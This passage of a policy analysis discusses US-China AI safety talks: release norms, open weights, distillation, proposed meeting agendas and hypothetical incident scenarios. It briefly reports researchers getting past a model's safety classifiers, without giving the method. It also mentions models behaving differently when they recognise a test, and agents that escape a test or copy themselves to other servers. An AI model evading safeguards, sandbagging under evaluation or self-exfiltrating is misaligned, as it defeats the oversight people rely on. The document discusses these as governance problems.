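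Notice would also test good faith better than the channel does now, because a government might be tempted to conceal an important run and would have some chance of being caught. A very large data centre is hard to hide, and if a company later released a powerful model that nobody had announced, the other side would know that a notice was missing. The test would be imperfect, since a model that stayed inside a company or an army might escape detection.

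The governments already have part of the information they would need. Chinese regulators can examine the training data and algorithms behind AI services, Poe Zhao told The Indian Express, although only when companies offer those services to the public. In May Bessent said Washington was consulting Google and OpenAI about when they would release new models. Both governments would need to learn about training runs earlier than this, and companies would object to telling a rival when to expect their next model. They would have less to object to if the threshold were high enough to cover only a few runs a year and the notice gave no release date.

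Officials could work on counting methods at the same time, perhaps by testing monitoring devices at one civilian data centre in each country. Caps should wait until those methods work.

Export controls fit better in the trade talks, where the two governments have bargained over them before and China can offer minerals in return. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group says the two sides might pick "something relatively easy" such as farm trade to build trust before turning to AI and chips. But they may not have time for that, because the trade truce expires on 10 January and the deadline for data centres to obtain licences is 17 February. Trade officials will therefore soon have to deal with rented chips, even if they are left off the AI agenda.

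## Could rules on releasing models be agreed first?

Rules about releasing AI models look easier to agree on than limits on computing power. Both countries already check some models before the public can use them, and neither would have to count the other's chips. But proposals range from discussing test methods to banning the publication of certain models. China's leading developers publish the weights of most of their models, while American developers keep the weights of their strongest models private, so the same rule could restrict one country's developers far more than the other's.

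### Mythos, Fable and the order of 12 June

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in a system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

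Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. By early June, these organisations had found more than 10,000 severe flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 more, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

None of the participants was Chinese. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander write for Brookings that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions of an emergency channel before the May summit. Jake Sullivan said he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the Biden-era dialogue, but that the team had not seemed very interested until Mythos appeared.

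Beijing had reason to worry about Mythos, a model that Anthropic was withholding from the public. Anthropic was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with the US government, and called such abilities another reason for America and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. Chinese banks could not use Mythos to look for security holes in their own systems. A norm of withholding dangerous models therefore favours whoever builds them first, unless it also covers who may use them while they are withheld.

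On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees, and the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

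The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method revealed nothing special, because weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. This is the company's account, and the government has not published a detailed one. On 26 June officials allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. They lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. In mid-July, though, only approved American users could use Mythos 5.

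The Fable order applied to allies as well as to China and lasted less than three weeks, but it showed that Washington could turn a safety concern about a released model into an export control overnight. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* mentions a Chinese state media article that accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. The order makes that accusation harder for American negotiators to answer.

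### What developers already have to do

American reviews are voluntary, at least officially. In May the government agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, and it had updated older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), went further. It told agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can hack, and to set the score at which the director of the National Security Agency would designate a model a "covered frontier model". The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, which the two would choose together. The order says that its section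 on this process does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. The order doesn't mention biological weapons.

Agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary review, and Fable came out after seven days. Anthropic says the government helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the order still came three days later. Developers could reasonably conclude that the review was optional but that Washington might still block a release.

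Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president on 9 September to release it. The secrecy also complicates diplomacy, because American officials can hardly ask China to match criteria they won't publish.

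Six companies signed a further set of voluntary commitments with Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes them as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. In early December the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these milestones defines what result should stop a release.

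MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that China's rules on generative AI, by contrast, have been binding since 2023. The security assessments these rules require have mostly concerned content, such as forbidden political speech, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The rules also fit chatbots better than model weights, which a developer can post on a foreign website for anyone to download.

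Chinese developers vary in how much other testing they report. Only five of the ten leading developers published any safety results alongside a release over the past year, according to a column in Jewish World Review. MacCarthy and Schonander also note that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refuses requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models do.

Chinese law requires models to be assessed, mainly for content, while the United States has a test for hacking ability but no general requirement to use it.

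### Five norms, from mild to demanding

| Norm | What it asks of the United States | What it asks of China |
|---|---|---|
| Compare test methods | Have its government testers and companies explain how they work | Send technical experts who can do the same |
| Test for cyber and biological misuse before release | Turn a voluntary review into a general expectation, and add biology | Add these dangers to its assessments, and cover downloadable weights |
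| Tell the other government of a dangerous capability | Reveal what a private American model can do, perhaps before American software is repaired | Reveal the same about Chinese models, including any in state laboratories |
| Release in stages | Continue roughly what Anthropic did with Mythos | Offer a model as an online service first and publish the weights later |
| Withhold open weights above a danger level | Little at present, though it would limit future open models | Keep its best models private once they reach that level |

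The order suits China better than it suits the United States. Washington would probably find it easier to accept a limit on open weights than to tell Beijing about a new hacking ability.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment recommended starting the talks with test methods. His *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) compares pre-release tests to crash tests for cars, but warns that AI tests are new and mostly unstandardised, and that models can change after release. The two sides could explain how they organise red teams, the people who try to make a model misbehave, but Singer would not have them share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or the specialist biological knowledge they feed into models.

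Such an exchange has become more practical since the failed meeting in Geneva. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. Scott Bessent's November list also included an exchange on testing.

But it isn't obvious who should attend. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with something to contribute and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions. China's responsibilities are also spread over many ministries, regulators and security services.

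Requiring developers to test their models would be a bigger commitment than exchanging testing methods, because somebody has to decide what happens when a model fails. Even requiring them only to publish test results would change current practice in China, where half the leading developers reported none.

Unlike a message on the incident channel, a warning to the other government about a dangerous capability would come before anything had gone wrong. It could also give away an advantage. The White House said in December that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". If a later discovery did, Washington would probably want to repair its own systems, and perhaps exploit the weakness, before telling Beijing. A warning is also useful only if the other government receives it. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the Chinese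 military did not connect a call the US defence secretary made on a line set up for crises.

Governments could start by warning each other about software flaws without describing the model that found them. The AI model Mythos found several in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. Linux's maintainers publish their fixes, so Chinese users benefit without access to the model.

Staged release gives defenders time to make such repairs. For example, a Chinese developer could run a new model on its own servers for three months before publishing the weights, while outside experts tested it and companies patched their software. The developer would lose some users because of the delay, but it could still run an open-weight business. If testers found something alarming during those months, the developer could still change the model or switch it off.

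To agree to withhold the weights of models above a danger level, the two governments would have to define that level. They might compare each new model with models that people can already download, much as Anthropic defended Fable by pointing out that weaker models could do the same things. But a relative limit would rise with every release. If a rule allowed each new open model to be 10% better at hacking than the last, the eighth release could be more than twice as good as the starting point (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1). A fixed limit avoids this but requires a test that both governments trust, which is another reason to compare testing methods first.

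Anthropic and its partners have drafted a way to score methods for getting past a model's safeguards. The score depends on how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the method helps with, how much effort it takes and how easily people can find it. This could be a starting point for a shared scale of danger, but it would need changes for open-weight models because users can remove their safeguards altogether.

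### The dispute over open weights

ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes Chinese firms as using open-weight releases to make up for lower-quality hardware. Open release also helps China cope with its shortage of chips, because developers need fewer chips to serve users who run the models on their own machines. It spreads Chinese models abroad too, and Chinese developers have chosen it as their way to get their technology into other people's products.

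When Cai Cuihong warned against using AI security to restrict open-source models, she was objecting to rules that only one country writes, not to tests as such. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that she supported exchanges on evaluation methods and red teams.

MacCarthy and Schonander advise American officials not to press China to restrict open models. They expect Beijing to see any pressure as a backdoor attempt to make its industry less competitive. They also point out that such pressure would contradict American policy, because the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan praised open models for their "geostrategic value". They suggest instead that experts from both countries work on making open models safer, which is an unsolved technical problem.

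The case for restricting open models is that nobody can recall downloaded weights. When the US government objected to Fable, Anthropic could switch it off, train a new classifier and turn it back on. It also kept 30 days of customer data to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. The developer of an open model can do none of this for copies people already have. MacCarthy and Schonander acknowledge part of the problem, citing a 2024 US government report that users can modify these models without the developer's knowledge.

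An article in Tech Policy Press proposes testing every model and requiring hosting companies to check that foreign open models have passed American safety tests. This would cover Chinese models without Beijing's agreement, but not copies on Chinese hosting sites. An American certificate is also the kind of framework Cai said China would not accept. The article suggests that China might adopt a similar system of its own, which would be easier to negotiate if each country recognised the other's tests.

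MacCarthy and Schonander have the better argument for models with modest abilities, because the benefits are clear and a safety dispute could end the talks. Their advice is harder to follow for a model that can hack as well as Mythos. If open models stay less than a year behind the best closed ones, anyone might be able to download something like the April 2026 version of Mythos by spring 2027. The Korea Times reports that Chinese firms have already unveiled what they call Mythos-like products.

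It is therefore safer for negotiators to leave open weights out of a first meeting than out of the next year of talks. Putting off the subject for too long would leave them with something they could not undo, as happened with multiple warheads in the 1970s.

China might adopt some limit on model release for its own reasons. A downloadable hacking tool would threaten Chinese banks and power grids as well as American ones, and Chinese regulators could no more recall it than anyone else could. MacCarthy and Schonander say release restrictions might enter the dialogue after the two sides have built some trust. Beijing could more easily accept a delay in releasing dangerous models if Chinese experts had measured the danger themselves.

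### Why distillation could derail a safety talk

Distillation, training one model on another's answers, has become part of the argument about release. Michael Kratsios, the top White House adviser on science and technology, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Fable to help create its K3 model. Reuters' report in The Korea Times dates the accusation to June, which may be wrong because the public could use Fable for only about three days that month. The report includes no reply from Moonshot, though Beijing rejects the general accusation.

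Fable's classifiers are separate systems that work alongside the model, so a developer that trained its own model on Fable's answers would not get the classifiers. The classifiers should keep most dangerous answers out of the training data, but that might not be enough. Anthropic attributes Mythos's hacking ability to its general skill in coding and reasoning, and a developer could copy some of that skill from harmless answers. If the developer then published its model's weights, anyone could use the model without the original safeguards.

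But the American complaint is mainly that Chinese companies are stealing valuable work. To settle it, officials would have to decide who owns a chatbot's answers, whether a company broke the chatbot's terms of use, and what penalty the company deserves. Washington would probably respond with sanctions or further export controls, and Beijing would bring up chips. To prove their case, American companies might also have to show how they detect suspicious accounts, which would help the people they want to keep out.

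A testing rule could address safety without settling the theft question. It would require a developer to check a model for dangerous abilities before release, however the model acquired them. Trade officials or courts could handle compensation separately. Washington tried to put distillation on the September agenda along with cyberattacks. But a Chinese company would have little reason to describe its training methods to American testers if the same officials were preparing penalties against it.

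### Abiri's proposal

Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin that the dialogue turn next to developers' duties before release. He called the incident channel a good first step but pointed out that it works only after a problem has occurred. He also wrote that an idea already adopted as American policy was an obstacle.

The American position may be less fixed than the June executive order suggests. The order rules out using its review as a mandatory licence, and both governments have signed the Carolina Principles against new AI rules. But the US government stopped a release when it was worried enough. Anthropic, which objected to that decision, has said that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

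Testing for cyber and biological misuse is the most promising duty to start with. Developers of open and closed models could test at the same point, before anyone outside gets access. Each government could write and enforce its own testing rule without handing a model to the other. China's internet regulator already has a filing system it could use, and the United States has testers who could extend their work from hacking to biology.

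In the earlier bargaining example, a testing rule was such a burden on China that it would accept the rule only in exchange for chips. If each country enforced testing on its own developers, the burden would be far smaller, and Beijing might agree without getting anything in return. The rule would also achieve less, because a government could let a favoured company pass an easy test. If the company published the model's weights, foreign experts could repeat the test and discover this. They could test a closed model only if its owner gave them access, so on this point China would have more reason than the United States to ask for proof.

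## What agendas have been proposed for the first meetings, and how do they compare?

Analysts in both countries have proposed agendas for the first meetings. Nearly all of them would leave out export controls on chips. They disagree mainly about whether one country's restraint should depend on the other's.

### From exchanges to constraints

In a Brookings article, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander propose a technical exchange that would involve no bargaining and would not aim even for shared norms. It would start with a short list of dangers: hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors such as defective code that could damage critical infrastructure. Experts would compare test methods and ways to keep a model inside a safe environment. Either side could contact the other between meetings if something urgent happened.

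MacCarthy and Schonander borrow part of this from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) expects each country to reduce the risks for its own reasons, whatever the other does. Talks would help both reduce the risks more effectively and let each see what the other is doing. As a rough guide to what Americans should share, Sheehan suggests that they should probably want even an adversary to have a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

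This approach does not require trust. Sheehan would not believe Chinese officials just because they say they take a risk very seriously, but thinks detailed discussion often shows whether they have put real work into it. That seems a good way to judge the officials taking part, but it is weaker evidence about Chinese developers, who may not listen to them.

Sheehan also says the dialogue must not become a place to trade safety for chips, and would walk away if that were all Beijing wanted. Safety work needs a lasting desire to solve the problem, so a government that does it as a grudging concession will do it badly. Singer likewise rejects any "chips for safety" deal. Sheehan's argument is convincing for research and testing. But a trade could still work for simple, visible acts, such as delaying the release of a model's weights for three months, because a government that does this has complied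 whether or not it cares about safety.

Christina Knight and Scott Singer propose that the talks aim for a shared understanding of the risks and for good practice in reducing them. Kyle Chan of Brookings would start even smaller, with "selective sharing" of limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that at the same event James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage. The two sides see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need.

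Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposes going beyond an exchange to a crisis management mechanism, with red lines on AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, model theft, and use of AI by outsiders such as terrorists. A red line on hacking would be much harder to agree on than one on terrorist use, because both governments hack each other and would have to restrict their own agencies. A red line on "model theft" would bring in the distillation dispute. The governments could set up the crisis mechanism first and add the red lines one by one.

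Chris McGuire goes further, proposing limits on both countries' AI alongside tighter chip controls. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) places him among the hawks who combine dialogue with maximum pressure. Chinese officials who share this view would probably treat his safety proposals as another way to hold China back.

### Slowing down together

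The most ambitious agenda came out shortly before the September talks. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the governments to discuss moderating the speed of AI development, so that methods of control could catch up. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking Washington to support such efforts. The report proposed five results:

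- an emergency line for AI
- a definition of a "genuine security threat"
- a regular working group
- open publication of research on controlling AI
- a joint statement by the presidents

The governments agreed to a version of the emergency line within weeks. They did not take up pacing, and Scott Bessent had already said that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

The second item takes its wording from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster, which wanted the talks to distinguish genuine security threats from "merely technological competition". The Center for American Progress considers this distinction the necessary starting point. But it could bring chips back into the talks, because the two governments disagree about whether chip controls address a security threat or competition. Negotiators could avoid this by defining threats by what an AI system does, such as copying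 itself to another company's servers, rather than by a government's motives.

The same post demanded that Washington first show that its rules work on its own companies, for instance through outside audits. That demand is easier to meet now that six American companies have since agreed to hire auditors, but harder because the government has not published its testing framework.

### Two proposals from Tsinghua

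Xiao Qian's list of narrow subjects includes scenario exercises, in which the two countries would work through an imagined AI crisis jointly or in parallel. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports her worry that one side could mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack, and an exercise would let officials make that mistake safely.

Her colleague Sun Chenghao proposes building on the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons. Under this proposal, other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, would join the statement, and China and the United States would add detailed ways to assess and control the risks. Sun thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two governments would have to agree on which uses to forbid. These talks would require military officers, but trade officials run the present dialogue.

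Sun also said that holding separate meetings on chips "may help create a better atmosphere", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. He and McGuire would both keep chips out of the AI talks, but Sun assumes they will be discussed elsewhere.

### The designs side by side

Most of these authors do not name a full delegation or say how their plan might fail, so parts of the table are inferences from what they propose.

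| Design | Chips | Gains at the first meeting | What each side discloses | Who must attend | Likeliest way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical exchange (MacCarthy and Schonander) | Separate talks, if any | Each learns how the other tests | Test methods and safeguards | Technical experts, with officials of matching rank | One side sends diplomats, as in 2024 |
| Parallel action (Sheehan) | No bargaining | US: a view of Chinese safeguards. China: American testing experience | Safety practices that add little capability | Regulators and testers | Neither government does much at home |
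| Shared view of risks (Knight and Singer) | Singer rejects a trade | A common list of dangers | Risk assessments and general test methods | Government testers, advised by developers | The sides use the same words differently |
| Crisis management (Triolo) | His red lines cover model theft, not chips | Each learns what the other would treat as hostile | Its own red lines | Cyber, intelligence and laboratory experts | Nobody can prove who crossed a line |
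| Mutual constraints (McGuire) | Excluded, while controls tighten | US: limits on Chinese AI. China: milder limits on American AI | Enough to check compliance | Officials who can bind developers | China refuses to give more than it gets |
| Narrow joint work (Xiao) | Not among her subjects | Working contacts and a shared vocabulary | Evaluation methods and definitions | Evaluators and crisis officials | The results never reach decision-makers |
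| Extended nuclear statement (Sun) | Separate meetings | More precise limits on a risk both accept | General rules for military AI | Military officers and nuclear specialists | A dispute over Taiwan stops military talks |
| Pacing (Center for American Progress) | Kept from dominating the meeting | China: a briefing on a real loss of control. US: Beijing's view on slowing down | Incident details and control research | Ministers, then scientists and companies | Neither side will slow down first |

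The designs near the top require so little that neither government needs anything in return. McGuire's requires a real concession from China and, with chips excluded, offers it little in return. Pacing could in principle compensate both sides, since each would gain from the other's restraint, but only if each could check that the other had slowed down.

### Where do the two countries' interests overlap?

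Two studies have tried to find suitable topics more systematically. For *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) read more than 40 US and Chinese policy and corporate documents in their original languages. They coded each document for the risks it raised and the ways of governing AI it favoured, then compared the two countries. They found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including worries about the reliability of AI systems and about algorithms that nobody can explain. Both countries' documents also supported consulting a wide range of groups and using AI itself to improve safety.

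This supports the reliability item on MacCarthy and Schonander's list, which might otherwise seem the least urgent of the three. But a government or company can endorse a principle in a document without having to act on it. Chinese and American authors can also both call for transparency but disagree about who should see what. The documents also predate Mythos and the hacking incidents of 2026, which made new subjects top priorities for both governments.

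Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, started from the dangers of cooperating. They asked whether joint work could advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give somebody a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They applied these questions to four kinds of safety work and judged two of them easier for rivals:

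- Shared protocols, including standards for reporting AI incidents, mostly write down what both sides already know.
- Methods of verification can confirm a claim, such as how much computing a training run used, without improving the model. Inspectors might still learn about a data centre's security, and a rival might build in a way to cheat. Developing the tools in the open would make that harder.

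They thought shared infrastructure and evaluations would be more difficult. Rivals could misuse shared computing power, and evaluations can reveal how to get the best performance out of a model. For instance, telling a model to "think step by step" helps a tester find its limits but also makes it better at many tasks.

This conflicts with most of the American designs, which begin with evaluations, as did Bessent's list for November. Singer is also a co-author of the study. The conflict is limited because Bucknall and colleagues consider it fairly safe to build test questions together or to study why tests are unreliable. The danger comes from sharing techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities and from giving a rival access to private models. Singer's own limits on what to share would avoid much of that danger. Still, the study gives a reason to agree on incident definitions before comparing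 tests.

The study did not measure the benefits of cooperation, and a topic can be safe because it achieves little. But some safe topics are useful. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and both countries were safer if the other had the locks.

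### An illustrative agenda for three meetings

The following agenda is an invented example, and neither government has proposed it. It assumes that the trade truce remains in effect after its expiry date of 10 January 2027.

| Date | Subject | What each government brings | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Definitions and incident thresholds | A draft definition and some incidents that are already public | A list of events to report, with deadlines |
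| April 2027 | Test methods | Results of its own tests on the same open-weight model | An account of where the results differ, and why |
| July 2027 | Notice of dangerous capabilities | The test result at which it would warn the other | One year of trial notices |
| By 1 February 2027, on a separate track | Chips and rented computing power | Trade and export-control officials | A decision on what to discuss before licences fall due on 17 February |

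Each of the three AI meetings builds on the one before. Officials cannot say which test result should trigger a warning until they have compared tests, and they cannot send the warning without a working channel. The agenda therefore starts with the subject the others depend on, which is also the easiest.

In January the officials could start from the three categories that Tsinghua CISS recommends: misuse by outsiders, malfunction and risks to society as a whole. They would then test their draft on real cases, asking, for example, whether Washington would have had to report the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face to Beijing if no Chinese company was affected. A low reporting threshold would produce so many alerts that officials stopped reading them, and a very high one might leave the line unused for years. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose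 a standing body that would write such definitions, share information routinely, set up notification and review incidents afterwards.

An open-weight model is convenient for April because neither side has to reveal a private one. Testers could check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a problem Sheehan raised at the Brookings event. They would compare scores but keep their most sensitive prompts private. Much of the expertise is in companies and universities, so Kimmel suggests asking for public comments on the agenda, as Washington did for its new trade board with China.

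The July meeting is the most likely to stall, because Washington would be reluctant to tell Beijing about a new hacking ability. If it does stall, the trial notices could cover only software flaws.

The chip track gives Beijing a date and a place to raise its main grievance, while Washington would promise only to attend. The date matters more than most because data centres abroad will need licences soon afterwards, and Washington also has something to lose if China reinstates its suspended controls on minerals. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions the action plan that the presidents agreed to draw up in Shenzhen, and they could write both calendars into it.

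Either government may announce new restrictions between meetings, so the agenda also needs a rule for that. One possible rule would require each government to notify the other government two days before it announces a restriction on chips, minerals or AI technology. The notified government could demand a meeting of the chip track within ten days and could retaliate in trade, but both would still have to attend the next AI meeting and keep the incident channel open.

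The notice is short so that companies cannot stockpile chips. Nvidia's sales of H200s and related chips to China averaged about $26 million a day in the three months to 25 October 2026. At that rate, companies could buy about $370 million of chips during two weeks' notice and about $53 million during two days' notice, though they would rush to buy more in both cases.

### If Washington issues a new chip rule

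Suppose that in March the US Commerce Department halves the amount of computing power a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence. American officials warn the Chinese trade team two days earlier. Beijing protests, calls a chip meeting and restricts exports of a mineral, but the testers still meet in April.

No one could force Beijing to take part in a comparison of tests, and it would lose little by cancelling one. The Shenzhen summit went ahead despite the November chip rule, and Ng describes both leaders as upbeat, but they also had tariffs, farm purchases and Taiwan to discuss. A technical meeting is easier to cancel than a summit, and the agenda's rule on new restrictions is meant to protect such meetings.

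To illustrate how much the rule could matter, using invented numbers, suppose there is a 40% chance of a serious trade dispute between one AI meeting and the next, and that half of such disputes would end the dialogue. The chance of reaching the third meeting is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If the rule reduced the share of disputes that end the dialogue to a quarter, the chance would rise to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

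The rule also requires US departments to coordinate, because the Treasury cannot warn Beijing of a new regulation if it does not know when another department will issue it. On the day of the November announcement, President Trump told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there", according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. American media reported that he had put off tougher limits. Bessent had meanwhile complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips.

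A law would be a bigger shock than a regulation. If Congress banned sales of advanced chips and restricted rentals, there would be much less to discuss on the chip track, and Beijing might decide that the separate track had been meant to placate it. The July meeting would probably not take place. The governments would still have the definitions from January, which is another reason to finish them early.

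### If each side blames the other for an AI incident

Suppose that in May, AI agents shut down the payment systems of several Chinese banks for nine hours. The traces point to an American model, and Chinese commentators accuse Washington of an attack. American officials suspect a Chinese company lost control of its own agents.

At first, neither government can know what caused an AI incident. Criminals may have used the model, or it may have escaped from a test. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends housing the channel in civilian agencies and handling clearly hostile acts by states elsewhere. That is sensible once the responsible party is known, but an alert has to go out before then. The January definitions should therefore base the duty to report on the damage, whatever the cause. If the evidence later points to a government, the case can move to diplomats or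 the military.

The contents of the American reply would also matter. Suppose Beijing initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the United States attacked on purpose. Washington could send checkable details, such as the developer's name and server logs, 80% of the time if the incident was an accident, but could produce convincing details only 20% of the time if it was an attack.

| American reply | Beijing's estimate that it was an attack |
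|---|---|
| Checkable details | 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.56) ≈ 10% |
| A bare denial, equally likely in either case | 30% |
| No details, when the agreement requires them | 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14) ≈ 63% |

With a simple hotline, Washington could deny the attack, but Beijing would learn nothing from the denial. A duty to send details would make an honest answer useful, but a government that sent nothing would look guilty. Washington would be wise to accept such a duty only if American developers had to report serious incidents to it quickly, since otherwise it might have no details to send. China would likewise need its companies to report incidents quickly.

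By May the testers would have met once, so they could at least ask each other whether the suspected model had shown this behaviour in tests. The July meeting could then begin with a joint review of the incident. The review might make it easier to agree on advance notice, because the Chinese banks would have just seen how useful a warning would have been.
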